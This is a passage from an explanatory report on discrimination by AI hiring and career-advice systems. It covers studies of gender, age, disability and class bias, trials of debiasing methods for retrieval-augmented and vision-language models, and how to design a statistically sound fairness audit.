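*Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* (Elass, 2024), a plan registered before the experiments, included résumés with no stated gender as a third condition. This helps in a correspondence experiment because a gap between men and women can't show whether the model penalizes one group or rewards the other. The experiment was in English and used American occupations and invented applicants. It measures how models treat résumés under controlled conditions and doesn't estimate how many women have lost jobs or pay.

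### New stereotypes from hiring feedback

The patterns in the Bocconi study follow the real labor market, so the models probably learned them in training. But a model can also form a stereotype from its context. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) describes an experiment by researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago with four invented ethnic groups: the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. Models assigned candidates to jobs and were then told whether each hire had succeeded. Every candidate had the same chance of success, and the training data could not have contained stereotypes about these groups.

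People who had played the same game earlier formed biases from the feedback. For instance, after a Tufa doctor failed, they were unlikely to hire another Tufa as a doctor. The models were even more likely than people to develop biases.

Such a bias can last because a model that avoids a group gets no further evidence about it. Suppose every hire has a 60% chance of success. The first Tufa doctor a model hires then has a 40% chance of failing, and if the model stops hiring Tufa doctors after a failure, it gets no later results to show that the failure was bad luck. A hiring system that keeps its past results in context could develop the same kind of bias against real groups. A correspondence test on the day of installation would miss this because the model would not yet have any feedback.

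### Age

Age is hard to isolate in a résumé. If a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old have the same ten years of experience, the older candidate has a long unexplained gap. If researchers fill the gap with more jobs, the two candidates no longer have equal qualifications. A stated date of birth is a cleaner cue, but many real résumés leave it out.

In research published in Nature in 2025, Guilbeault and colleagues found a bias involving both age and gender. According to Stanford University (2025), ChatGPT wrote résumés that made women younger and less experienced than men, even though it started from the same information about both. It also rated older men higher. Because the model supplied the ages itself, an experiment that varied only a stated age would have missed part of the problem. The invented details could also make later discrimination look justified, since a screener that prefers the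 man's résumé for its greater experience would be relying on a relevant qualification that ChatGPT made up.

Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) varied age and gender on synthetic Mexican résumés and found that the effects differed by occupation. An average over all jobs can therefore hide age bias, just as it hid gender bias in the Bocconi study. For the same reason, results from American office jobs may not hold in other countries or for other kinds of work.

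### Disability

A disability can be relevant to career advice, so identical answers aren't always the right standard for fairness. Someone who mentions a health condition may want to know which workplace adjustments to ask for, and a model that ignored the condition would give them worse advice.

Lange, Koutsouleris and colleagues, in *Generating Job Recommendations for People With Schizophrenia Spectrum Disorder*, asked Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 for job suggestions. Both models mostly suggested jobs in a narrow range of occupations, with template-like workplace adjustments. The researchers conclude that the models underestimate what people with severe mental illness can do.

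Similar tendencies appeared in the control analyses outside psychiatry, so schizophrenia alone doesn't explain the result. But the experiment tested advice, and employers' screening tools could behave differently. An advisory model may suggest undemanding jobs as a precaution, while a screening model might lower a candidate's score because of an employment gap caused by illness, even if the résumé never mentions the illness. Testing for this would require pairs of résumés with gaps of equal length but different explanations.

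A better test of career advice would keep a person's education, skills and interests the same and compare the range of jobs suggested with and without the diagnosis. Extra advice about adjustments would count as a reasonable response, but dropping skilled occupations from the list would count as bias.

### Social class

*Mapping the use of large language models in hiring decisions* lists socioeconomic background, along with gender, age and ethnicity, among the characteristics by which hiring outcomes remain unequal. Applicants rarely state their class, so experiments have to use indirect cues such as an address, school or dialect. These cues usually convey more than class, since an address can also suggest race and a long commute, and a dialect can suggest race and region.

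Education is especially difficult to test as a signal of social class because it is also a qualification. An audit of AI tools for screening start-ups found that they favored founders from elite universities. The tools could be favoring high social status, or treating a degree from those universities as evidence of ability. Swapping a famous university for an unknown one can't distinguish between these explanations.

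Researchers can better isolate the effect of class by choosing pairs in which the other information is the same. They could use two neighborhoods with different incomes but similar racial composition and the same distance from the workplace, or two schools with equal exam results, one free and one charging high fees. For dialect, they could write the same interview answer in two dialects, keeping the facts and level of detail the same. If a model still rated applicants from the richer neighborhood or the fee-paying school higher, class would be a much more convincing explanation.

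### Whether people follow biased advice

Employers often have a person make the final decision, and that person could correct a model's bias or pass it on. In a 2025 University of Washington experiment, 528 people screened résumés for 16 occupations, some of them with recommendations from a simulated AI system. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, they chose equally qualified candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favored one race, they favored that race too, in up to 90% of their choices.

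A reviewer can produce a skew that large without accepting every recommendation. Suppose a system always recommends the white candidate out of two equally good ones. If the reviewer accepts 80% of the recommendations and picks at random in the remaining cases, the reviewer chooses the white candidate 90% of the time.

Because the candidates were equally qualified, the participants had little reason to reject the advice. They might rely on it less if the recommended candidate were clearly less qualified. But shortlists often contain several people with similar qualifications, and a reviewer who sees only one recommendation at a time can't easily tell that the system keeps favoring the same group.

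## Trials of debiasing methods

If reviewers tend to follow biased recommendations, developers can't rely on those reviewers to correct a system and have to reduce the bias earlier. Researchers have tried changing the retrieved text, the ranking, the generator, and the processing of graphs and images. Most of these changes lowered a bias score in the researchers' own tests, but the gains were often much smaller with another model or retriever. A lower score also doesn't always mean fairer answers.

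### Filtering and summarizing retrieved text

FairFilter, a method from *The Other Side of the Coin*, removes suspect documents before the generator answers. Zhang, Li and colleagues used each model to screen its own documents. The model receives the query with one document at a time and outputs whether the document could introduce bias. It then checks the rejected documents again and restores any critical to the answer.

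The table shows how often three models agreed with the 1,000 stereotyped statements from the team's earlier test.

| Model and retriever | No documents | Web pages | Web, filtered | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, BM25 | 2.3% | 40.7% | 5.6% | 16.7% | 22.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Contriever | 2.3% | 57.1% | 4.4% | 43.1% | 6.0% |
| Mistral 7B, BM25 | 33.5% | 37.4% | 38.4% | 32.0% | 30.8% |
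| Mistral 7B, Contriever | 33.5% | 39.6% | 42.6% | 35.6% | 36.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, BM25 | 5.9% | 15.2% | 4.3% | 15.4% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, Contriever | 5.9% | 25.0% | 4.2% | 16.3% | 4.4% |

The filter worked well for Llama 3 8B but barely helped Mistral. Mistral's accuracy on a separate set of factual questions also hardly changed, so Mistral probably let nearly every document through. With Wikipedia, the smallest model improved greatly when Contriever supplied the documents but got worse when BM25 did. The paper doesn't explain this, but a model that small may be bad at recognizing bias. With filtered Wikipedia pages, the smallest model answered 10% to 11% of the factual questions correctly, no better than without retrieval.

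Some of FairFilter's success may come from discarding all the retrieved documents. In one published example, a statement linked a Black woman's race to her love of soul food. FairFilter discarded every document, and the model rejected the statement. Llama 3 8B's scores with the filter are all close to its score without documents, which would fit this explanation. On the factual questions, though, its accuracy with web pages from BM25 was 24.7% with the filter and 24.6% without, so the filter evidently kept the pages needed to answer them.

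A summarizer rewrites documents instead of removing them. Hu and colleagues selected toxic dialogues for retrieval and had GPT-3.5 Turbo summarize the retrieved ones concisely. This reduced the toxicity of the GPT models' replies more than any other change they tried. Keyword search and reranking made little difference, and expanding the query helped slightly. But toxicity is mostly about tone, so a politely worded summary can still contain a stereotype from the original dialogue.

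Zhang and colleagues, who sorted sentences by stereotype, tested summaries on BBQ, which measures stereotyping more directly. They asked GPT-3.5 for a neutral summary without stereotypical wording. The summaries removed 87% of the increase in bias that stereotyped documents had caused in GPT-3.5, but only 41% in Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and 44% in Qwen2.5 14B. Accuracy on BBQ did not fall, but the team didn't test other kinds of questions, where a summary might leave out a detail that the answer needs.

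### Training the retriever

Zhang, Li and colleagues also tried to stop harmful documents from being among the top results. Their method, FairFT, retrains the embedder with feedback from the generator. For each training query, it retrieves 20 documents and measures how likely the generator is to give the fair answer with each one. It then sets a target for how strongly the retriever should prefer each document:

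target share of a document ∝ exp(probability of the fair answer ÷ 0.1)

If there were only two documents, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, their target shares would be 98% and 2%. Training adjusts the embedder until the shares it assigns are close to these targets.

FairFT cut Llama 3.2 1B's agreement with stereotypes from 57.1% to 24.2% with web pages, but only from 43.1% to 39.9% with Wikipedia. For the two larger models, no version of FairFT lowered agreement by more than three percentage points. Accuracy on the factual questions barely changed.

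A retriever trained on feedback from the 1B model usually helped the larger models more than one trained on their own feedback. The team attributes this to retrieval's stronger effect on the small model, which gives a clearer training signal. However, they trained that retriever with a learning rate ten times as high, so it may simply have changed more.

In the soul food example, the original retriever found a history of the cuisine, while the FairFT retriever found an article about racial bias in crime news. That article may help a model reject a stereotyped statement, but it would be of little use to someone asking about food.

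### Reranking to a bias limit

FairFT, like the reverse-biased embedders described earlier, requires retraining the embedder. Reranking avoids this by changing only which of the retrieved documents reach the generator. In *ReFaRAG*, Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues split a corpus of political statements into liberal and conservative halves. For each query, their system finds the best match in each half and chooses between the two at random, with a probability set by the developer. In a test with 200 questions and four generators, the balance of the answers changed roughly linearly with this probability. But ReFaRAG supplies only one document per query, and it uses the same odds even when one of the two is a much better match.

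The same team's later method, FARO, handles several documents and takes relevance into account. Zhao and colleagues use the position weights they had estimated for each generator to predict the bias of its answers. FARO then works as follows:

1. Retrieve the 20 most relevant documents for every query, and note each one's relevance score and group. A woman's biography counts as +1 and a man's as −1.
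2. Choose a value for μ, which sets how strongly the ranking should favor one group.
3. Adjust the score of every document in every possible position: adjusted score = relevance − (μ ÷ number of queries) × position weight × group.
4. For each query separately, assign documents to positions so that the total adjusted score is as high as possible. This is a standard assignment problem, which the Hungarian algorithm solves exactly.
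5. Repeat for 81 values of μ between −20 and 20. Keep the most relevant set of rankings whose predicted bias over all the queries is between −0.1 and 0.1.

The adjustment is needed because the limit applies to all the queries together, so a choice for one query affects what is acceptable for the others. Once μ is set, each query can be solved separately.

Suppose there are 200 queries, μ is −20, and the two positions have weights of 0.5 and 0.2. A woman's biography gains 0.05 in first place or 0.02 in second, and a man's loses the same amounts. For one query, the best matches are two men with relevance scores of 0.84 and 0.83 and a woman with 0.80. Relevance alone would select the two men, but their adjusted scores total 1.60, while placing the woman first and the better-matching man second gives 1.67. FARO therefore selects the woman and that man, which lowers the total relevance before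 adjustment by 0.03.

The table shows some of the gender results. A relevance of 1 means FARO kept the best matches, and 0 means it chose the worst of the 20 candidates.

| Generator | Documents | Bias, ordinary ranking | Bias, FARO | Relevance, FARO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | −0.80 | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | −0.66 | −0.13 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 | −0.49 | −0.09 | 0.84 |
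| Gemma 2 9B | 5 | −0.42 | −0.25 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2 | −0.76 | −0.02 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5 | −0.48 | −0.09 | 0.95 |

Across gender and politics, the predicted bias was within the limit in all 24 tests, but the measured bias was within it in 17. Gemma's measured bias was outside the limit in all three political tests. FARO kept the original documents in those tests, apparently because the formula wrongly predicted that they already met the limit.

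Zhao and colleagues compared FARO with linear programming, a general optimization method that allows fractional placements. Both methods preserved relevance about equally well, but linear programming found no solution in two tests where FARO did. This is odd, because any ranking that meets the limit should also be a valid solution to the looser linear program. Either the solver failed for a technical reason or FARO's rankings only nearly met the limit. FARO was faster with more than about 40 candidates per query.

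These tests measure how much reranking lowers similarity scores, but not whether it causes wrong answers. Reranking couldn't cause an error on the gender questions because each had two correct answers. FARO also needs a group label for every document, and many corpora don't have these labels.

### Fair exposure

While FARO aims for balanced answers, fair-ranking methods from search research aim for fair exposure, which gives each group a fair share of the visible positions. *Towards FairRAG* (Tikoo, 2026) compared four rankers on 4,800 Wikipedia biographies, half of them about women. GPT-4o mini received five biographies and named influential people in a field.

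The standard ranker used only similarity scores. The stochastic ranker, which Tikoo took from work by Kim and Diaz, drew documents at random, with better matches more likely to be drawn. The forced-exposure ranker was meant to give equal numbers of men and women. The representative stochastic ranker tracked women's share of exposure as it filled the list, giving more weight to higher positions, and adjusted the odds to bring that share towards 50%.

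| Ranker | Women's share of exposure | Women among people cited | Correct citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.5% | 13.4% | 86.5% |
| Stochastic | 9.4% | 11.0% | 77.9% |
| Forced exposure | 29.2% | 35.1% | 87.5% |
| Representative stochastic | 52.3% | 63.0% | 61.0% |

As in the embedder experiments, randomness alone didn't help. Forced exposure helped more, but equal numbers of men's and women's biographies don't get equal exposure if the women's rank lower. If each position has a weight of 1/rank, for example, the last two documents in a list of five make up 40% of the list but get only 20% of the exposure.

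The representative stochastic ranker came closest to equal exposure, but women then made up 63% of the people cited, and correct citations fell by more than 25 percentage points. Tikoo attributes this drop to the ranker promoting less relevant documents. Forced exposure was less balanced but caused no such drop, so it may be the better choice where accurate citations matter. The study is small and used only one generator.

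### Prompts and preference tuning

Developers can also leave the documents unchanged and try to make the generator less susceptible to their biases. Zhang and colleagues compared several such methods. *In-context learning* put four worked examples of unbiased answers before the question. *Dual directional prompting* first replaced the social groups with placeholders and asked for a prediction. It then used that prediction to guide the final answer and told the model to ignore stereotypes.

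They also tried *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which changes the model itself. DPO trains the model on pairs of replies to make the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. The training data contained 8,000 dialogues about gender, each with a less biased and a more biased reply.

The table gives Diff-Bias scores for ambiguous gender questions, with the summarizer for comparison. All rows except the first use stereotyped documents, and a dash means the paper gives no result.

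| Method | GPT-3.5 | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 5.16 | 10.02 | −2.38 | 5.65 |
| Stereotypes, no remedy | 14.53 | 24.01 | 4.61 | 14.68 |
| Worked examples | 25.20 | 21.78 | 2.43 | – |
| Dual directional prompting | 0.00 | 23.00 | 16.76 | – |
| Summarizer | 6.38 | 18.30 | −3.42 | – |
| DPO | – | 21.68 | 3.32 | 10.06 |

Dual directional prompting reduced the 7B Qwen model's score to 0.69 without documents, but with documents it had almost no effect on that model and made the 14B model much more biased. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retrieved text overwhelms the instructions. That could explain why the prompt failed to help, but not why it made the 14B model more biased than it was without the prompt. The placeholder step may produce a definite guess, which the model then repeats instead of answering "unknown".

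DPO lowered the score of every model it was used on, but mainly by reducing the bias the model already had. The tuned 7B model scored 6.25 without documents, so stereotypes still raised its score by 15.4 points, compared with 14.0 before tuning. Llama became somewhat less sensitive, with stereotypes raising its score by 6.6 points instead of 9.0. The summarizer worked better than DPO for the 7B model, and for the 14B model the two methods left biases of about equal size in opposite directions. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe DPO as a robust remedy.

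### Changing knowledge graph embeddings

For a knowledge graph, developers can change how they train the embedding. *Adversarial training* adds a second model that predicts a person's gender from their vector. Training rewards the embedding for predicting true facts and penalizes it when the second model predicts gender correctly, so the vectors gradually lose information about gender. *Constrained training* sets a rule or penalty directly, such as a penalty for any difference between a person's scores for "male" and "female".

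In the toy example of Ana, a strong constraint would move her vector to (1, 0), where "nurse" and "banker" have equal scores. But "female" and "male" would both score zero, so the embedding could no longer predict a missing gender. If Ana really is a nurse, the embedding would also lose some evidence for the right answer.

Adversarial training removes only the gender information that the second model can detect, so a stronger model may still find gender in the vectors. Links to a women's college or a sports league can reveal it even if the graph has no gender relation. Developers should test the finished embedding with a new classifier. They should also compare the accuracy of the embedding's predictions for men and women, because hiding gender doesn't guarantee equal accuracy.

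### Changing how models use images

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) present a method called CED in *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding*. CED combines a model's predictions for a picture with its predictions for an imagined version showing a person from another group. It uses 1,000 photographs per group to find the direction in the image vectors that separates, for example, men from women. It then shifts the picture's vectors along that direction, without editing the picture itself, and runs both versions through the language model.

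For each new word, CED finds the layer, among the middle and later ones, where the two versions disagree most. It combines their predictions at that layer and skips the remaining layers. The weights given to the two predictions depend on each word's uncertainty, but with the published settings they always lie between 41% and 59%, so the result is close to a plain average. If "lawyer" had a probability of 70% with one version and 40% with the other, and "legal secretary" was the only alternative, the combined probability would be roughly 55%. To avoid implausible words, CED excludes any word whose probability with the original picture is less than a tenth of the most likely word's.

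In one test, models chose between two occupations for a picture and its gender-swapped copy. CED reduced the bias score from 23.2 to 7.9 for LLaVA-1.5, from 15.7 to 4.1 for Qwen3-VL, and from 16.2 to 9.1 for InternVL2. Accuracy fell from 77.7% to 76.0% for Qwen3-VL and rose for the other two models. On MMBench, a test of general ability, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on average. Prompting the models to explain possible biases before answering reduced bias less than CED did and lowered MMBench accuracy by almost nine points.

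Bias scores for stereotyped words and positive tone don't measure whether a description is still accurate after debiasing. In one example, the original model called a female chief executive "attractive" and described a brown jacket and white shirt. With CED, it called her professional but described the clothes as pink and white. At least one of the two descriptions must be wrong about the clothes.

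Like BAIR, the correction for multimodal RAG, *ViD* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) aims to make a model rely more on the image. The researchers tried five attention masks, which block some connections between image patches and words. They chose the one that lets words draw on the image while limiting the influence of associations from language training. The mask requires no retraining.

On COCO images, ViD raised LLaVA's score from 0.671 to 0.998, where 1 is best. But on FACET, another model, Shikra, fell from 0.918 to 0.890. Accuracy on a test of whether objects were present rose slightly for LLaVA and fell by 0.8 and 1.9 points for the other two models. The published scoring formula gives 0 for a correct gender and 1 for a wrong one, which contradicts the results table, so the two values are presumably reversed in the formula.

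Developers could also use preference tuning on images, with pairs of accurate and stereotyped descriptions. These pairs need to be balanced (*balanced preference optimization*), because if every rejected description called a nurse a woman, the model could learn to call all nurses men. Including equal numbers of male and female nurses, and always preferring the accurate description, would remove that shortcut, though other cues, such as clothing, could still be unbalanced.

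### When a better score is not fairer

As in the tests with several documents, refusals can make a biased model look balanced. In the ReFaRAG test, Gemma scored −0.145 without documents, but it refused 85.5% of the questions, and the score implies that it chose the liberal option for all 29 questions it answered. With one retrieved document, it scored −0.20, which looks more biased, but it answered 92% of the questions and only about 61% of its answers were liberal.

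Zhao and colleagues state that a refusal is not evidence of fairness, but they report refusal rates for ordinary ranking and not for FARO, so some of Gemma's improvement on gender could come from more refusals. Hu and colleagues count refusals on BBQ as unbiased. ViD's score leaves out descriptions that don't mention gender, so a model could score well by mentioning gender only for the easiest pictures. A fair comparison of debiasing methods requires both the refusal rate and the balance among the remaining answers.

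A gap between groups can also shrink because the model gets worse for everyone. In one of Xiao and colleagues' examples, the original model gave the correct occupation, legal secretary, a probability of 93.7% for one picture and 77.3% for the gender-swapped copy. After the prompt about possible biases, these fell to 15.7% and 6.0%. The gap narrowed from 16.4 to 9.7 percentage points, but the model now favored the wrong answer for both pictures.

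### Other groups and other models

An overall improvement can hide harm to a smaller group. With Wikipedia pages, FairFT trained on Llama 3 8B's own feedback reduced that model's agreement with stereotypes from 16.3% to 15.0%. Agreement fell for statements about race, but rose from 3 to 7 of the 36 statements about disability and from 7 to 11 of the 55 about sexual orientation. These increases could be due to chance because the counts are small. Correcting one subject at a time is also risky, since Hu and colleagues found that biased documents about nationality could affect answers about race.

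Many remedies also depend on the model they were developed for. FairFilter raised GPT-4o mini's agreement with stereotypes from 22.6% to 25.6% with web pages retrieved by Contriever. Xiao and colleagues chose the strength of CED's adjustment separately for each model and dataset. FARO's position weights differ between generators, so replacing the generator would mean estimating them again. However, the weights for politics still reduced bias on a new set of political questions.

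### Choosing the target

Every remedy also requires deciding what result would be fair. If the model answers every question, FARO's limit of 0.1 allows between 45% and 55% of the answers to favor one group. For politics, this treats an equal split between liberal and conservative answers as fair. On a question about the effects of animal agriculture on society and the environment, the liberal option discusses environmental damage, while the conservative one discusses personal choice and rural economies. An even split avoids favoring one party's view, but it doesn't show which option answers the question better.

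Equal shares can be a bad target. One test of CED asked LLaVA to match faces from four racial groups to words that included "terrorist". The original model chose Black faces 39% of the time and white faces 12%. With CED, these shares were 29% and 25%, close to the target of 25% for each group. The choices were less racist by that measure. But a model would get a perfect score by picking every group equally often, even though nobody's face shows that they are a terrorist.

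## How a fairness audit is designed

An auditor also has to choose which definition of fairness to test, and should do so before seeing any results. For example, a company might claim that its hiring assistant treats men and women equally. The assistant reads a résumé, retrieves passages from the company's job descriptions, interview guides and notes on past hires, and recommends whether to invite the applicant to an interview. The claim could mean that equal shares of men and women are invited, that equally qualified men and women are invited at equal rates, or that changing the name on a résumé doesn't change the recommendation. The assistant could pass one of these tests and fail another.

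### Planning the test

One testable claim is that the assistant's invitation rates for men and women differ by no more than two percentage points for engineering jobs. This claim specifies the groups, the outcome and the limit. It covers only one kind of job because gaps in opposite directions can cancel out when jobs are pooled.

What an auditor can learn depends on their access to the system. Outside auditors often have only black-box access, which means they can submit résumés and read the recommendations. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann et al., 2026) lists query costs, rate limits and data protection law as further obstacles. Black-box access is enough to detect a gap, but to find the cause, an auditor usually needs to see and change the retrieved documents.

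*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) recommends that the design of a test set start with defining the target population, meaning the people the system will assess. Here that is everyone who applies for the company's engineering jobs. Real applications show what happens to these people, but the men and women may differ in experience, so a gap between them doesn't prove that the assistant reacts to gender. A correspondence test, which uses invented résumés matched except for gender, can show whether it does. Because the invented résumés may not resemble real ones, a thorough audit would use both methods.

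The test should also present applicants the way the product does. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that asking a model to choose between groups gives different results from asking about each group separately. Step-by-step reasoning had little effect on bias in separate questions but reinforced it in comparisons. If the assistant rates one résumé at a time, a test that makes it pick between two people could mismeasure its bias.

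### Three measures of equality

*Statistical parity*, also known as demographic parity, requires the assistant to select the same share of each group. *Equal opportunity* requires it to select the same share of the qualified people in each group. The *impact ratio* compares selection rates by division instead of subtraction:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

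If the assistant invites 40% of the men and 30% of the women, it misses statistical parity by 10 percentage points, and the women's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. That is below the 0.80 threshold of the *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US agencies adopted in 1978. A ratio below 0.80 counts as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group, but not proof of illegal discrimination.

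The ratio and the difference can give opposite impressions. With invitation rates of 90% for men and 80% for women, the difference is 10 points but the ratio is 0.89, which passes even though the assistant rejects women twice as often as men. With rates of 2% and 1%, the difference is only 1 point but the ratio is 0.50. Auditors should therefore publish the rates themselves.

The rule's legal future is uncertain. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that the guidelines depend on an unconstitutional reading of employment law. According to the National Law Review, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) planned to rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026, but the rescission wouldn't bind other agencies. Allen and Timko report in *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal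 Opposition* that four states have written liability for unequal outcomes into their own laws, and that some have formally adopted the guidelines. An auditor can still use 0.80 as a warning sign, although there is no statistical reason to prefer it to 0.75 or 0.85.

### Why the criteria can conflict

Suppose 40 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants are qualified. An assistant that invites exactly those 70 people satisfies equal opportunity, because it invites every qualified person. But it fails statistical parity, with the same impact ratio of 0.75 as before. No assistant can invite exactly the qualified applicants and also invite equal shares of both groups when the groups' qualification rates differ.

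An assistant that makes mistakes can satisfy both criteria only if its mistakes are unequal. For example, it could invite 80% of the qualified people in each group (32 men and 24 women), then add 3 unqualified men and 11 unqualified women to reach 35 of each. An unqualified woman would then have a 16% chance of an invitation, compared with 5% for an unqualified man.

Equal opportunity seems the better standard if the company has a reliable measure of who is qualified. If the measure is past managers' ratings, any bias in those ratings becomes part of the standard. Statistical parity doesn't depend on such a measure, so it can expose an unfair job requirement, but it can't distinguish an unfair requirement from a real difference in qualifications. The two standards don't conflict in a correspondence test, where the groups are equally qualified by design.

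### Finding the source of a gap

There is no standard procedure for tracing a gap to the corpus, the retriever or the generator. The steps here combine designs from the experiments described earlier, and no published audit appears to have used them all together.

The auditor first runs the same résumés with four kinds of context: none, neutral text of the usual length, stereotyped text (such as notes claiming that men make better engineers), and the same text with the genders reversed. A fifth run uses the assistant's normal retrieval. These results are invented:

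| Context | Men invited | Women invited | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 39% | 2 |
| Neutral | 40% | 37% | 3 |
| Stereotyped | 43% | 30% | 13 |
| Reversed | 36% | 40% | −4 |
| Normal retrieval | 40% | 30% | 10 |

The 2-point gap without context comes from the generator. Neutral text barely changes it, so the longer prompt isn't the main problem. Several of the published experiments couldn't rule out prompt length as the main problem. The stereotyped and reversed texts produce gaps 17 points apart, so the generator does respond to content. Normal retrieval has nearly the same effect as the stereotyped text, so it is worth reading what the assistant has been retrieving.

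The next step is to swap the retriever and the generator while keeping the corpus the same. These gaps, in percentage points, are also invented:

| | Original generator | Other generator |
|---|---|---|
| Original retriever | 10 | 5 |
| Other retriever | 4 | 3 |

Replacing the retriever lowers the gap by 6 points with the original generator but by only 2 with the other. How much of the gap the retriever causes therefore depends on the generator, so the auditor should report all four results. If no retriever helps, the corpus is a likely cause, and removing the suspect notes would test this. An auditor can also keep the retriever and change which retrieved documents reach the generator, as Zhao and colleagues did with their reranker.

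With matched résumés, the auditor can also test whether the name affects the search. In one run, each version of a résumé retrieves its own documents. In the other, both versions receive the documents retrieved for the first version. If the gap between versions is smaller in the second run, some of it came from the name changing which documents the system retrieved. The auditor should also repeat a run without changing anything, since a model's random word choices can produce small differences by themselves.

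### How many cases are enough

A small audit can easily miss a real gap. For two groups of equal size, the formula from Singh and colleagues gives

cases per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (gap − tolerance)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the expected selection rates. The 1.96 sets the *significance level* at 5%, which is the chance of reporting a gap when there isn't one. The 0.84 sets the *power* at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a gap of the expected size.

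With no tolerance, an auditor needs about 1,560 cases per group to distinguish a rate of 50% from one of 45%. Distinguishing 40% from 30% takes only about 350 per group, because doubling the gap cuts the number of cases to roughly a quarter. To show that a true gap of 5 points exceeds a tolerance of 2, the auditor needs about 4,340 cases per group, because the relevant distance is only 3 points.

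Testing for equal opportunity takes more cases than testing for statistical parity because only qualified applicants count. If a fifth of applicants are qualified, an audit needs 7,800 applicants per group to find 1,560 qualified ones in each. In an example with an income prediction model, Singh and colleagues needed about 1.6 times as many cases for equal opportunity as for statistical parity.

Auditing intersecting groups requires even more cases. Two genders and four racial categories make eight groups, which need about 12,500 cases at 1,560 each. If the smallest group makes up 2% of applicants, a simple random sample would need 78,000 people to include 1,560 from that group. Sampling each group separately avoids the need for such a large sample, but only if the smallest group has enough applicants. Singh and colleagues leave open how best to share information across many small groups.

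Matched résumés can considerably reduce the number of résumés needed, because the two versions usually get the same recommendation. If changing the name favors the man in 6% of pairs and the woman in 1%, the gap is 5 percentage points, and about 210 pairs are enough to detect it. Running the same résumés repeatedly doesn't replace adding more résumés. Ten runs of 156 résumés give 1,560 answers, but these provide little evidence of how the assistant would treat other applicants.

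The impact ratio is also uncertain, especially in small samples. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women and the rates of 40% and 30%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.66 to 0.85, so even an audit of this size couldn't rule out a true ratio above 0.80. With 100 of each, the interval runs from 0.51 to 1.10.

### Setting the threshold and counting the comparisons

Failing to find a gap doesn't show that a system is fair, since the audit may have been too small to detect one. Singh and colleagues suggest that an outside auditor assume the gap is within tolerance until the data show otherwise, while a company testing its own system might assume the gap is too large until the data show it is within tolerance.

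*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) used the stricter approach. Eight models scored invented applicants with Chilean surnames that were either common or associated with the elite. Before the test, Abdullah X decided to treat any difference within 0.10 standard deviations as practically zero. Five models were within that margin. GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano showed no detectable preference for elite names, but their results were too imprecise to establish equal treatment. Llama 4 Maverick had a statistically significant preference (p = 0.040), but the difference was only 0.095 standard deviations. An audit based only on significance would have flagged Llama and cleared the two GPT models.

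Significance is also misleading when an auditor makes many comparisons. With 20 independent comparisons and no real gaps, there is a 64% chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level. The *Benjamini–Hochberg* correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. For five tests, the auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The last p-value that is no larger than its limit is significant, and so are all those before it. With p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30, the first three are significant. Without the correction, the fourth would be too.

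Abdullah X applied this correction to the secondary tests, and only one model's results remained significant. Qwen 3.7 Max gave lower scores whenever a surname was visible, by 2.7 points for elite names, 3.3 for common ones and 5.8 for rare ones. The effect appears to come from names in general, and auditors would have missed it without a nameless condition.

### Refusals and the final report

The assistant may sometimes decline to make a recommendation. If an auditor leaves these cases out, a gap can disappear:

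| | Invited | Rejected | No recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 men | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| 100 women | 30 | 45 | 25 |

Among the applicants who got a recommendation, the assistant invited 40% of the men and 40% of the women. Among all applicants, it invited 40% of the men and 30% of the women, so the impact ratio is 0.75 again. The 25 women without a recommendation may lose nothing if a recruiter reads their applications carefully, but they lose their chance of an interview if the company's software treats a missing recommendation as a rejection.

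Refusal rates can differ sharply between groups. Abdullah X also asked models to infer social status from a surname alone and allowed them to decline. Gemini 3.6 Flash inferred a status for every elite surname and declined for every common or rare one. Claude Sonnet 5 inferred a status for every elite surname, 45% of the common ones and 70% of the rare ones.

An audit report should give the number of applicants with each outcome in each group, the rates and ratios with their confidence intervals, and every comparison made, including those that found no disparity. It should also state the date and the versions of the generator, retriever and corpus. Hartmann and colleagues argue that an estimate with its uncertainty is often more informative than a pass or fail. If a decision is necessary, they suggest declaring a violation only when the whole interval is beyond the legal limit. This protects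 companies from false accusations, but a small audit will rarely find a violation.

### Choosing queries that narrow the uncertainty

Hartmann and colleagues developed Bounded Active Fairness Auditing (BAFA) to get a precise estimate from fewer queries. It is for systems that output a score, such as a model's confidence that a biography describes a nurse. The researchers measure accuracy by AUC, the probability that the model scores a random nurse's biography above a random non-nurse's. If AUC is 0.95 for men's biographies and 0.91 for women's, the gap is 0.04.

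The auditor starts with a large pool of texts whose correct labels and groups are known, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Query the system on a small sample that represents each group.
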